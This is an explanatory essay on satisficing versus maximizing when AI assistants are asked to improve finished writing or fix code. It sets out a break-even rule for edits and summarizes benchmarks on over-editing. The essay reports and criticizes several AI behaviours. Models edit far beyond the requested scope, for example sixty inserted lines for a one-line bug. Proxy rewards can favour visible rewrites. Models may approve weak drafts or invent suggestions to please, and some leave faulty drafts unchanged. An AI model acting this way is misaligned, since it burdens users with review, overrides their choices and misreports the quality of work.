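# Satisficing and Maximizing in AI Assistants Asked to Improve Finished Work

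## Satisficing, maximizing and the request to improve a draft

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs built on large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. People use them to write and to revise existing work, such as an email, a report or a function in a computer program. Often users write only "improve this" and don't say how good the result must be or what can stay unchanged. Some of these drafts have real faults, while others are finished work, meaning that the expected gain from any further edit is too small to justify making it.

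Maximizing means choosing whatever scores highest on the measure in use, however small the gain. Satisficing means accepting the first option that meets a set standard, instead of searching for the best one. A maximizer considers almost every draft unfinished, because some rewording nearly always scores a little higher. A satisficer can read a draft, find that it meets the standard and leave it alone. The questions are whether an assistant should ever do that, what current models do instead, and whether developers can train and measure restraint, which means making only the changes a draft needs, if any.

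### Simon's account of satisficing

The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know every alternative, can work out what each would lead to, and rank all the outcomes on one consistent scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex, and proposed a simpler procedure within their abilities.

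Simon's Nobel lecture of 1978 traces his doubts about maximizing to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. Two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together and kept disagreeing about how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The textbook remedy was to shift funds until the last dollar bought as much in one use as in the other. The managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure how spending affected results. They also disagreed about what a playground was, with one manager seeing a green space and the other a place where children play with adult guidance. Anyone editing prose is in much the same position, because no formula relates a paragraph's value to the hours spent on it, and two competent readers may want different things from it.

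In Simon's procedure, the chooser has to search for alternatives, usually one after another. Before or during the search, the chooser forms an aspiration level, the standard that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and stops at the first alternative that reaches it. Someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer above that price. When several qualities matter and have no common unit, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, the chooser sets a level for each and accepts an alternative that reaches all of them.

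The 1955 paper did not name this behavior. Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a follow-up article a year later, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research. In the basic model they describe, a person sets an aspiration level and searches until an alternative meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the person adjusts the level and searches again. In one study they describe, virtually all online used-car dealers price their stock this way, starting high and cutting the price at fixed intervals until the car sells. In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, though a persistent chooser may widen the search before lowering the level.

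The case for satisficing rests on limits of time, knowledge and computing power. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences, but a player who stopped on finding a clearly winning line had to examine fewer than 100. Theories that take such limits seriously are called theories of bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, they relax or reject the idealized conditions of perfect rationality.

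Simon himself raised the obvious objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices were satisfactory. One answer is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both at once. Another is that extra money may add less and less satisfaction, in which case a pass-or-fail scale is a fair approximation to the true one. The second answer applies better to drafts, because more polish adds little once a parent can follow a school notice at first reading. But where the gains do not level off, as with a contract in which one loose phrase could cost a fortune, a satisficer needs a very high standard.

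According to Artinger and colleagues, optimization is the right benchmark when the chooser knows all the alternatives, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and satisficing typically does worse in that setting. But satisficing can beat more complex methods when the chooser cannot list what might happen. An assistant that receives a draft and a two-word instruction seems closer to this second situation, since it may not know who will read the text, what the text has to achieve or what the author has already tried and rejected.

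### Optimal stopping and fixed constraints

Mathematicians have a theory of when to stop searching that looks very like satisficing and is in fact a form of maximizing, with the cost of the search counted in. Thomas Ferguson, in *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of a text on optimal stopping, works through the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, independently, from a distribution that the seller knows. Each offer costs the seller an amount *c* to obtain. Write *V*\* for the expected net return under the best possible rule. A seller who turns down an offer is back at the beginning and can expect *V*\* from there, so the seller should accept an offer *X* exactly when it is at least *V*\*. That gives an equation for the threshold:

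*V*\* = E[max(*X*, *V*\*)] − *c*, which rearranges to E[(*X* − *V*\*)⁺] = *c*.

The expression (*X* − *V*\*)⁺ is the amount by which an offer exceeds the threshold, or zero if it falls short. The seller sets the threshold where the expected improvement from one more offer equals the cost of getting it. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side is (1 − *V*\*)²/2, so *V*\* = 1 − √(2*c*) for any cost up to one half. At a cost of 0.02 per offer, the seller should take the first offer of at least 0.8, which takes five offers on average to find. If the cost falls to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the average search doubles to ten offers.

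This seller and a satisficer both accept the first offer above a threshold, but they set the threshold differently. The optimal seller calculates it from the cost and the distribution of offers. Simon solved a version of the same problem in an appendix to the 1955 paper, with a separate acceptance price for each day, and pointed out that the seller would need almost complete information about all future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. In his lecture, Simon granted that adjustable aspiration levels might in the long run lead to the same choices as the optimal calculation. The satisficer has the advantage of not needing to do that calculation.

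Keeping old versions of a draft is not by itself a reason to go on producing new ones. A writer can return to an earlier version, while a house seller may lose a buyer by refusing an offer. But Ferguson shows that with a constant cost per offer and a known distribution of offers, the same threshold for accepting an offer is optimal whether or not the seller can return to past ones.

Satisficing also resembles meeting a fixed constraint. Simon compared it to linear programming, a method of planning under limits, in which checking that a plan is feasible is separate from finding the best one. A mobilization plan is feasible if it needs no more workers and steel than the economy has. A planner can add a minimum pay-off to these limits and accept any plan that meets them all, without looking for a better one. But a constraint doesn't change when no plan satisfies it; the problem simply has no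 solution. A satisficer who finds no acceptable option lowers the aspiration level or searches more widely. For someone writing a summary, "at most 200 words" is a constraint, while "clear enough for busy parents" is an aspiration level that may shift with the deadline and with what earlier attempts have shown to be possible.

### Four replies to one request

Suppose that a school has written the following summary for parents (the example is invented) and asks an assistant to improve it.

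> Millbrook School will install carbon dioxide monitors in its twelve classrooms this fall. Stale air makes pupils drowsy, and teachers often cannot tell when a room needs fresh air. Each monitor shows a green, amber or red light. When the light turns amber, the teacher opens a window; when it turns red, the class also leaves the room for five minutes. The monitors will cut absences.
>
> The project will cost $1,800. The parents' association has raised $1,100, and the school will pay the rest from its maintenance budget. The custodian will fit the monitors during the October break and check them once a term.
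>
> Two pupils in each class will write down the readings every morning and afternoon. In February the science teacher will compare the readings with those from a trial week a year earlier. The school will publish the results on its website and share them with four nearby schools that have asked about the project.
>
> If the air has improved, the school will keep the monitors and add one in the library. If it has not, the school will ask the city to inspect the ventilation. Parents with questions can write to the school office before October.

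The text is clear and covers what parents need to know, but the claim "The monitors will cut absences" is doubtful. The monitors only measure the air. Absences would fall only if teachers acted on the lights, the air improved, and fewer pupils fell ill as a result. The summary contains no evidence that this would happen, and the school plans to compare air readings but not to count absences.

The assistant could leave the text unchanged and reply, "This is ready to send. It covers the purpose, the cost, the schedule and the follow-up, and I would leave it as it is." Leaving the work unchanged, with or without an explanation, is abstention. This reply is right if the school has good evidence about absences and left it out for brevity, but if the school has no such evidence, the reply is over-abstention because the text needed a change.

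The assistant could also leave the text alone and suggest optional changes: "The summary works as it stands. Do you have evidence that the monitors will cut absences? If not, 'may cut' would be safer." The author then decides whether to make the change, and has only a little work to do if they want it.

A minimal edit would return the whole summary with the original sentence changed to "The monitors may cut absences" and a note pointing to the change. The other 199 words would stay as the school wrote them.

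Or the assistant could produce a full rewrite, which might begin: "This fall, Millbrook School is launching an exciting initiative to create healthier, more focused classrooms. Our state-of-the-art monitors will help pupils breathe easier, concentrate better and miss fewer days of school." This version keeps the doubtful claim and adds others, and someone at the school must check every line against the original to find out what else has changed. A more careful rewrite would fix the claim, but it would still hide a one-word correction among dozens of unnecessary changes.

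Simon's procedure fits this situation if the draft counts as the first alternative. The assistant sets separate minimum levels for clarity, completeness and accuracy. The summary is clear and complete enough, but its sentence about absences is not accurate enough. A satisficing assistant therefore looks only for a new wording of that sentence and stops at the first one that is safe to print. If the summary had not included that sentence, the assistant would have changed nothing. Whether it should make the edit or only suggest it depends on who has the facts, and here only the school knows what evidence it holds.

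### Edit distance

Researchers usually need a number to describe how much an assistant has changed a draft. One such number is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or words that turn one text into another.

Changing "The monitors will cut absences." to "The monitors may cut absences." takes three character substitutions and a deletion (*will*, *mill*, *mall*, *mayl*, *may*), so the edit distance is 4. Dividing by the original sentence's 31 characters, including spaces and the period, gives about 0.13. Counted in words, the distance is 1, or 0.2 when divided by the original's five words. "Fewer pupils should miss school." is about as cautious as the version with "may", but all five words differ from the original, so the word distance is 5 and the normalized figure is 1.

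Edit distance measures only how much a text has changed. "The monitors won't cut absences" is one word and four characters away from the original, the same distance as the version with "may", but it means the opposite of what the school meant. Any study that uses edit distance has to check separately whether the edited text is right.

### How assistants are trained

An assistant's training has a good deal of influence on which of the four replies it tends to give. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then shape its behavior, commonly with a mix of three methods. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce sample replies written by people or other models. In preference comparison, a human or machine rater picks the better of two replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely.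 In reinforcement learning, the model's replies are scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

The score is a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want. If raters tend to prefer replies that show visible work, for instance, a model can earn a higher score by rewriting the school's summary than by approving it, regardless of what the school would have preferred. Training toward the highest score is maximizing. Theorists have looked for milder alternatives to maximizing, partly because an agent built to satisfice may not remain a satisficer. One alternative is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted range of actions.

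Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning effort is how much of this reasoning a model does on a request, and users or developers can often adjust it.

An assistant's change to code is usually a patch, a record of which lines to remove and which to add. Developers often judge a patch by running a test suite, a set of automatic checks that the program does what it should. A test suite is a fixed constraint in Simon's sense. A one-line patch and a sixty-line patch score the same if both pass, unless someone also measures their size.

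## When leaving a draft unchanged is the right answer

Someone has to check every edit, and an edit may introduce an error or remove something the author put there on purpose. The gain from further edits usually shrinks as a draft improves, so at some point the next edit probably won't be worth the work and the risk. An assistant that can tell when a draft has reached that point should say so and leave the text alone. Each step of this argument is open to objection, and the claim about what the assistant should do needs the most defense.

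### What an edit costs and what it gains

The most obvious drawback of a full rewrite of the Millbrook summary is that it takes far longer to check than a single marked change. A rewrite might also introduce errors, such as changing "once a term" to "regularly" or leaving out that the class goes outside only on a red light. If it uses phrases like "state-of-the-art", parents used to plain notices from the school may wonder who wrote it.

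Deliberate choices are harder to protect because the assistant often can't see the reasons for them. The summary gives the project's cost and the amount raised but not the $700 difference. Perhaps nobody thought to include it, or perhaps the parents' association asked the school not to sound as if it wanted more money. In the second case, an assistant that adds the figure undoes a decision without knowing that anyone made it. Language models can even change an essay's meaning while editing its style.

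When a draft has separate faults and the editor fixes the worst ones first, each edit helps less than the one before. A wrong date matters more than an unclear sentence, which matters more than a clumsy phrase. But some changes only work together. If a report's main finding is on page nine, the report may need a new order, and moving any one paragraph would make it worse. An assistant that considered only small edits would find none worth making and wrongly call the report finished. Before leaving the draft unchanged, it should consider the reorganization as a single change.

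Nearly any text longer than a line can probably be improved, which is a common objection to leaving a draft unchanged. But the assistant has to find a better version and recognize it as better, and the user has to confirm that it is. Once the expected improvement no longer justifies that work, the assistant should stop, as Ferguson's house seller does. A user who trusted the assistant completely could skip the checking, which would leave only the assistant's own work to weigh against the improvement.

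### The break-even rule

A simple inequality puts these costs and gains together. The assistant should make an edit only if

*p*·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*h* + *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the edit helps, *g* is the gain if it does, *h* is the harm if it does not, and *c* is the cost of reviewing it. The user pays *c* whether or not the edit turns out to be good. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*h* + *c*) / (*g* + *h*).

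Suppose the benefit of an edit that helps is *g* = 4, the harm of one that fails is *h* = 3, and the effort of checking one marked change is *c* = 1, with all three measured in units of that effort. The threshold is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 4/7, so the assistant should be at least about 57% sure that the edit helps before making it. If the benefit and harm were equal and checking took no effort, the threshold would be one half.

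These numbers could apply to changing "The monitors will cut absences" to "The monitors may cut absences". If the school has no evidence about absences, the edit removes a promise the school can't support, which is worth 4. If the school has evidence, the edit weakens a true statement and does 3 units of harm. The first case seems more likely, since the summary offers no such evidence. At *p* = 0.8, the expected gain is 3.2 and the expected loss is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the edit is worth making. At *p* = 0.5, the gain is 2 and the loss is 2.5, so the assistant should leave the sentence unchanged.

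The rest of the summary offers much smaller gains. Changing "drowsy" to "sleepy" might be worth half a unit to a few readers, but checking it takes a full unit. Whenever *c* is at least as large as *g*, the threshold is 1 or more, so no degree of confidence justifies the edit. Most optional rewording of a clear text probably falls in this group.

The assistant should apply the rule to each change it could make separately. Suppose a careful full rewrite also corrects the claim about absences, adds nothing else of value and takes 2 units to check. At *p* = 0.8 it still passes, with a gain of 3.2 against a loss of 2.6, but it leaves the school only 0.6 better off, compared with 1.6 for the one-word edit. An assistant that compared the rewrite only with doing nothing would miss the better option.

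A user who reverses every bad edit brings *h* close to zero, but finding those edits takes more careful reading, which raises *c*. If *h* falls from 3 to 0 while *c* rises from 1 to 2, the threshold moves only from 4/7 to 1/2. Some people would still object that an unwanted edit does no harm because the user can discard it. This objection is weak for a chat reply that returns a whole new text with no marks, but stronger for an editor that marks each change and lets the user reject it with one click, since *h* and *c* are then both low.

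In practice nobody can put exact numbers on *g* and *h* for a paragraph, so the rule is more useful for showing which facts should make an assistant more cautious. It also depends on a good estimate of *p*. An assistant that believes its edits help 80% of the time, when they help only half the time, will damage finished work even if it follows the rule.

### Suggesting a change instead of making it

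The same kind of calculation works for a change that the assistant only suggests. Suppose reading a suggestion reduces its value to the school by 0.5, making the change reduces it by another 1, and the school accepts the suggestion only if it is right. The expected value of suggesting is *p*·(4 − 1) − 0.5. The table compares this with the value of making the edit, using the same *g*, *h* and *c* as before. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

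| Chance that the change helps | Make the edit | Suggest it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 | −0.2 | Do nothing |
| 40% | −1.2 | 0.7 | Suggest |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.9 | Suggest |
| 95% | 2.65 | 2.35 | Edit |

With these numbers, making a suggestion is better than saying nothing once *p* passes 1/6, and making an edit is better than a suggestion only above 7/8. For the sentence about absences, where *p* is 80%, editing is better than leaving it alone, but asking the school about its evidence is better still. This result assumes that the author can judge the suggestion. Someone writing in a second language who asks whether a preposition is correct may be unable to, and then the assistant should just correct it.

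A flat "no change needed" is the right reply when no change meets even the lower bar. It takes a few seconds to read and gives a clear answer. Optional suggestions protect the user when the assistant has missed some context, but ten of them at 0.5 each take more effort to read than most single edits are worth. And if an assistant attaches five suggestions to every approval, users will stop believing that any draft is ready. So the assistant should include only suggestions worth reading, and separate possible faults from matters of taste. For the school, that would mean asking one question about absences and leaving out any comment on "drowsy".

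### Scope and intent in the developers' documents

Someone who writes "improve this" seems to have already decided that the text should change, so an assistant that returns it untouched may appear to have ignored the request. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a document about how their models should behave, including how they should interpret requests like this one.

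*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Substantive edits to an essay's content would be too liberal if the user asked for better flow, because that user probably doesn't want radical changes. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them. It should also respect standards the user never mentioned, such as keeping code in its current programming language.

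If the school had asked only for better flow, this guidance would have Claude leave the claim about absences in place and mention the problem. The passage doesn't settle whether making no edits at all can satisfy "improve this". But Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish a user's immediate desire from their final goal. The school's immediate desire is an improved summary, and its final goal is a notice that parents can understand and rely on. If the notice already meets that goal, telling the school so is more useful than rewording it. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, so Claude should say that it has changed nothing and let the user ask for more.

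OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, describes a reorganization of the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and act with care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quoted the passages that bear most directly on an ambiguous request. In them, OpenAI says that a model fails in cases users did not foresee if it follows instructions only literally or aims at immediate approval, but that a model that "privately decides" what someone wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user.

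For finished work, this counts against rewriting a text merely because the user asked to "improve" it, and against silently assuming that the user only wanted reassurance. An assistant that says the draft is ready, explains why and offers to keep working seems to fit both companies' guidance, though neither passage explicitly mentions finished drafts.

An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to keep strictly to the agreed scope of a task, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Models were to ask first if a wider scope would substantially improve the result, tailor their actions narrowly to the objective, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI listed generating text among the possible side effects because it can use up the user's time and money. These passages mainly concern agents that act in the world, for example by booking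 flights or deleting email. But in one example, a coding assistant fixes a memory leak by changing only the function responsible, and the same kind of restraint applies to revising a draft.

Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. One difference is that the section on controlling side effects was a rule no user could override, and is now a default that users can explicitly switch off. That seems reasonable for editing. A writer who says "change anything you like" has accepted the extra checking, so the assistant has less reason to hold back.

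The assistant may not know the user's standard, and a summary that is good enough for a school website may not be good enough for a grant application. This is an objection to leaving a draft unchanged, but it also applies to rewriting, because the assistant can't be confident that its rewrite meets the standard either. It can state the standard it has assumed, as in "this is ready to send to parents", so that the user can correct a wrong guess in one line. In the earlier version, OpenAI similarly recommended that a model facing an unclear request make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they list needless clarifying questions among the habits that make an assistant annoying.

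Past conversations can help an assistant guess what the user wants. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new Model Spec has a subsection on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend and prefer. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, so style depends more on the user's preferences. If the school has accepted three plain notices without complaint, an assistant with access to those conversations has some idea of what the school considers good enough.

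All of this describes intended behavior. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Those rates cover the whole document, so a model could score well and still over-edit. Coding agents still edit code that needs no change.

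### When to believe that a draft is fine

Approving a draft takes almost no effort, and most authors like approval. A user who reads "this is ready to send" can't easily tell whether the assistant checked the text carefully, barely read it or wanted to please. This is a serious objection to leaving a draft unchanged, because the approval is of little use to a user who can't trust it.

The reliability of an assistant's approval depends on how well it can tell finished drafts from faulty ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of submitted drafts are finished and the assistant approves 90% of those. If it also approves 10% of the faulty drafts, then out of 100 drafts it approves 27 finished ones and 7 faulty ones, so about 79% of its approvals are right. If it instead approves 40% of the faulty drafts, it lets 28 of them through, and only 49% of its approvals are right, even though it treats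 finished drafts the same way. A developer who rewarded a model for leaving good drafts alone, without checking what it did with bad ones, could easily produce an assistant that approves many bad drafts too.

The developers' honesty rules are against false approval. Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, so Claude should not praise a weak draft to be kind. They also forbid it to do deliberately worse work while implying that the work is its best. An assistant that approves a draft to save effort, while implying that it has checked the draft, would break that rule. OpenAI compared the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say "yes" to everything. In one of its examples, a user who is short of money wants help with code and polishing emails, and is wondering about a paid plan. The model should say that the free plan may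 still serve the user well. This advises the user to leave things as they are, for a specific reason and against the seller's interest.

Suggesting edits can also be a form of flattery. If a user clearly expects a list of improvements, an assistant can please them by inventing some. A better safeguard is to give a verdict specific enough to check. A user can check "The steps for amber and red lights are clear, and the costs add up" against the draft, which they can't do with "Looks great!" A specific verdict doesn't prove that the assistant read carefully, since a model can write plausible reasons for a judgment it reached some other way, but its errors are easier to notice.

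The harm from wrongly approving a draft depends on whether the user notices the fault. A user who notices it only has to send another message, but one who trusts the approval will send out the draft with the fault still in it. An assistant should therefore be more willing to approve a text that the user will read again than one that goes straight to the printer.

### Five hard cases

A bad edit does more harm in a legal text. A lease may repeat "the Premises" twelve times because any variation could suggest that the parties meant something else. An editor who changes one to "the property" for style gains little and may start a dispute. With *g* = 4, *c* = 1 and *h* raised to 30, the assistant would need to be 91% sure before editing. But missing a real fault in a lease may also be very expensive. If correcting a loose clause is worth 30, and the burdens of reading a suggestion and acting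 on it stay at 0.5 and 1, a suggestion is worth making once the chance of a fault reaches about 2%. So the assistant should leave the wording alone but readily raise doubts, preferably with the advice to ask a lawyer.

If a student is trying to learn how to build an argument, a perfect rewrite could improve the essay and teach the student nothing. Askell and Carlsmith accept a user's reliance on Claude when the user would endorse it on reflection, but they treat the case differently when someone has said they want to improve their own abilities. The assistant should then name the weakest step in the argument and leave the student to repair it. The assistant is abstaining from a draft that needs changes, but this counts as over-abstention only if the user wanted the text fixed, as someone who needs a cover letter by five o'clock usually does.

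Mistakes are harder for an assistant to identify in a poem than in a school notice, because departures from normal usage are weak evidence of a mistake in a poem. In the invented line "The rain came and the rain came and nobody called," an editor of business prose would cut the repetition, which may be the best thing in the line. For most edits to a poem, *p* is therefore low, and *h* is high because the edit could remove a deliberate choice. But the assistant shouldn't approve every poem for this reason. If the author says that the poem is a sonnet and it has thirteen lines, the assistant should mention the missing line and ask whether it was intended.

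A user who explicitly orders a rewrite has already decided that there will be a new version. *OpenAI's our approach to the model spec* says the company wants models to follow applicable instructions "even when some people might disagree with the result". Askell and Carlsmith likewise let Claude voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but expect it to attempt the fix the user's way. The assistant can say in one sentence that the original was ready to send, and should then do the rewrite properly. Returning nearly the same text and calling it a rewrite would be dishonest. Often the order also sets a new standard. A summary that is ready to send to parents still needs work if the school wants it rewritten for seven-year-olds.

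In the last case, a user who has already had four rounds of changes asks for another. The request is some evidence that the draft falls short of a standard the user hasn't stated. In Simon's account, aspiration levels can rise when good options are easy to find, and four quick revisions may have raised this user's. But the request doesn't show which change would help, so *p* for any particular edit barely changes. The assistant should ask what still bothers the user, and say which version it thinks is best and why. If the user names a problem, the assistant can work on it. If not, the assistant should repeat that the text is ready rather than invent a fault to justify more changes. If the user still wants a new version, the assistant should write it and keep the earlier one available.

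## Code repairs that change more than the bug requires

An assistant has to edit a program that has a real fault, but it can over-edit by changing far more than the request or the fault requires, even if the result is correct. Test suites often miss over-editing, as Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) found in *Edit, But Verify*, an audit of two sets of code-editing tasks. One set, EDIT-Bench, uses real requests from programmers. Among its test suites that exercised less than three quarters of the edited lines, 59% would not have caught changes outside the part the user asked about. In one task, the tests only count how many layers of a certain kind the model has added to a neural network, so a model could add the right number, make an unrequested change to the size of the network's filters, and still pass.

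To measure over-editing, researchers need to know how small a correct repair could have been. They can find out by breaking a working program themselves.

### Excess edit distance

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They put one or two small faults into each solution, such as changing `<` to `<=`, flipping True to False or shifting a list index by one, and kept the broken function only if it failed its tests. Undoing the faults is a small repair known to be correct. Half of the tasks need a change to a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none needs changes to more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

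Call the broken function *C*, the known repair *G* and the model's repair *M*. Excess edit distance is

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*),

where *d* is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer version, ignoring comments and formatting. Suppose a function of 100 tokens has a one-token fault. The known repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model makes that repair and also inserts 60 tokens of its own, its distance is 61/160, or about 0.38, so the excess is 0.37. A model that returned the broken function untouched would score slightly below zero, which looks like perfect restraint. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the tests.

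A short change can still make code harder to follow, for example by nesting one condition inside another. The second measure, added cognitive complexity, accounts for this. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting, and the measure subtracts the known repair's score from the score of the model's repair.

To check both measures against human judgment, Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs without saying which model wrote them. When most of the developers preferred one repair, it had the lower excess edit distance 94.8% of the time if they were judging ease of review and 96.9% if they were judging faithfulness to the original. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time. The agreement on edit distance is strong, although it comes from only three volunteers, whom the researchers knew personally.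 It may not carry over to bigger changes. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), patch size does not measure review effort, because a long, explicit implementation may be easier to understand than a short, complex one.

### Sixty new lines for a one-line bug

One function in the benchmark had an off-by-one error (a boundary was one step too high or too low). Correcting a single line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validated the inputs, converted them to a particular data type, masked missing values and resampled a curve. It passed the same five tests.

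Zhu and colleagues gave the same broken function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among those that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, depending on the model.

### Results by model and the preservation instruction

The main experiment compared two requests. The plain one was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other ended with a preservation instruction, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives results for seven of the models at their highest reasoning effort.

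| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, with instruction | Mean excess, plain request | Mean excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
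| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Under the plain request, Claude Opus 4.7 had both the highest pass rate and the smallest excess of these seven, so a model doesn't have to make large edits to repair code reliably. GPT-5.5 also fixed most of the bugs, but its excess was about four times as large. Newer releases did not always edit less. The excess fell from 0.44 for GPT-5 to 0.30 for GPT-5.5, but it rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

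The preservation instruction reduced the excess in all 50 settings that Zhu and colleagues tested, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two settings. The mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points to 83.7%. If the extra code had been helping models make correct repairs, asking for less of it should have lowered the pass rate.

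About two thirds of the excess remained, though. The word "complete" in both requests may have invited additions. Zhu and colleagues reduced the excess further by using stricter wording with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its mean excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the standard instruction, 0.035 when they asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when they allowed only three changed lines. Its pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%. But no task in this benchmark needs more than two changed lines, and a three-line limit could seriously harm a repair that needs ten.

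Larger models did not reliably make smaller repairs. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the bigger models generally fixed more bugs, but the mean excess among successful repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess either, though Zhu and colleagues trained small models to edit less.

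Models did best on faults in slice bounds, which set where a piece of a list starts and ends, and fixed 87.4% of them. These repairs also had the largest mean excess of any fault type, 0.353, so harder bugs don't explain the large edits. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a one-token slip can look like evidence of missing checks or unsafe indexing, so the model treats the surrounding code as unreliable.

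### Edit precision and bug recall

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also broke working programs, but they scored each edit separately. They had language models introduce single-line bugs of five broad kinds, including faulty assignments and faulty checks, and discarded any bug that the tests didn't catch. They then combined up to four bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one would be unlikely to affect another. Removing the programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly left 5,751 programs.

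To score a repair, they match the model's edits to the known bugs. For each bug, they take a copy of the program in which every other bug is correctly fixed, insert the model's edit for this one and run the tests. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the tests pass for bug *i* and 0 if they fail. In the basic version of the two measures,

precision = Σ *s*ᵢ·|*E*ᵢ| / |*Ê*| and recall = Σ *s*ᵢ / *k*,

where |*E*ᵢ| is the number of lines in the known fix for bug *i*, |*Ê*| is the number of lines the model edited, and *k* is the number of bugs. Recall is the share of bugs fixed, and precision is roughly the share of edited lines that needed editing. A model that fixes two one-line bugs by editing ten lines has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The published scores are more generous, crediting up to two extra lines per bug if the model's own fix depends on them.

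Even when told to make minimal edits, some models scored poorly on precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs with a precision of 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed 79.0% with a precision of 45.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.1-Codex, but its precision was 71.8%. GPT-5.1-Codex's recall was also lower than its pass rate, which can happen when a model rewrites so much that its working code can no longer be matched to the individual bugs.

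Without the instruction to edit minimally, precision fell for every model in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. When Chai and colleagues let models revise failed repairs, with or without access to the tests, the models fixed more bugs but were generally no more precise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision even with access to the test results.

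### What the extra changes are

Zhu and colleagues sorted the largest over-edits into five types. They started from 8,195 passing repairs by five leading models on an expanded set of tasks. Nearly a third of these repairs were no larger than the known repair, and 530 (about 6%) had an excess of at least 0.5. The table covers those 530. The shares add up to more than 100% because a repair can belong to several types.

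| Type of over-edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | A fix to one check on numeric data also adds JSON parsing and new error handling |
| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% | Dictionaries and loops replace a simple count of fruit |
| Contract drift: different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | A log with one record per line becomes a single JSON array |
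| Feature accretion: unrequested polish | 23.6% | A plot gains extra lines, labels, a legend and a grid |
| Dependency fallback: backup resources or built-in data | 3.2% | The function gets its own hard-coded word list |

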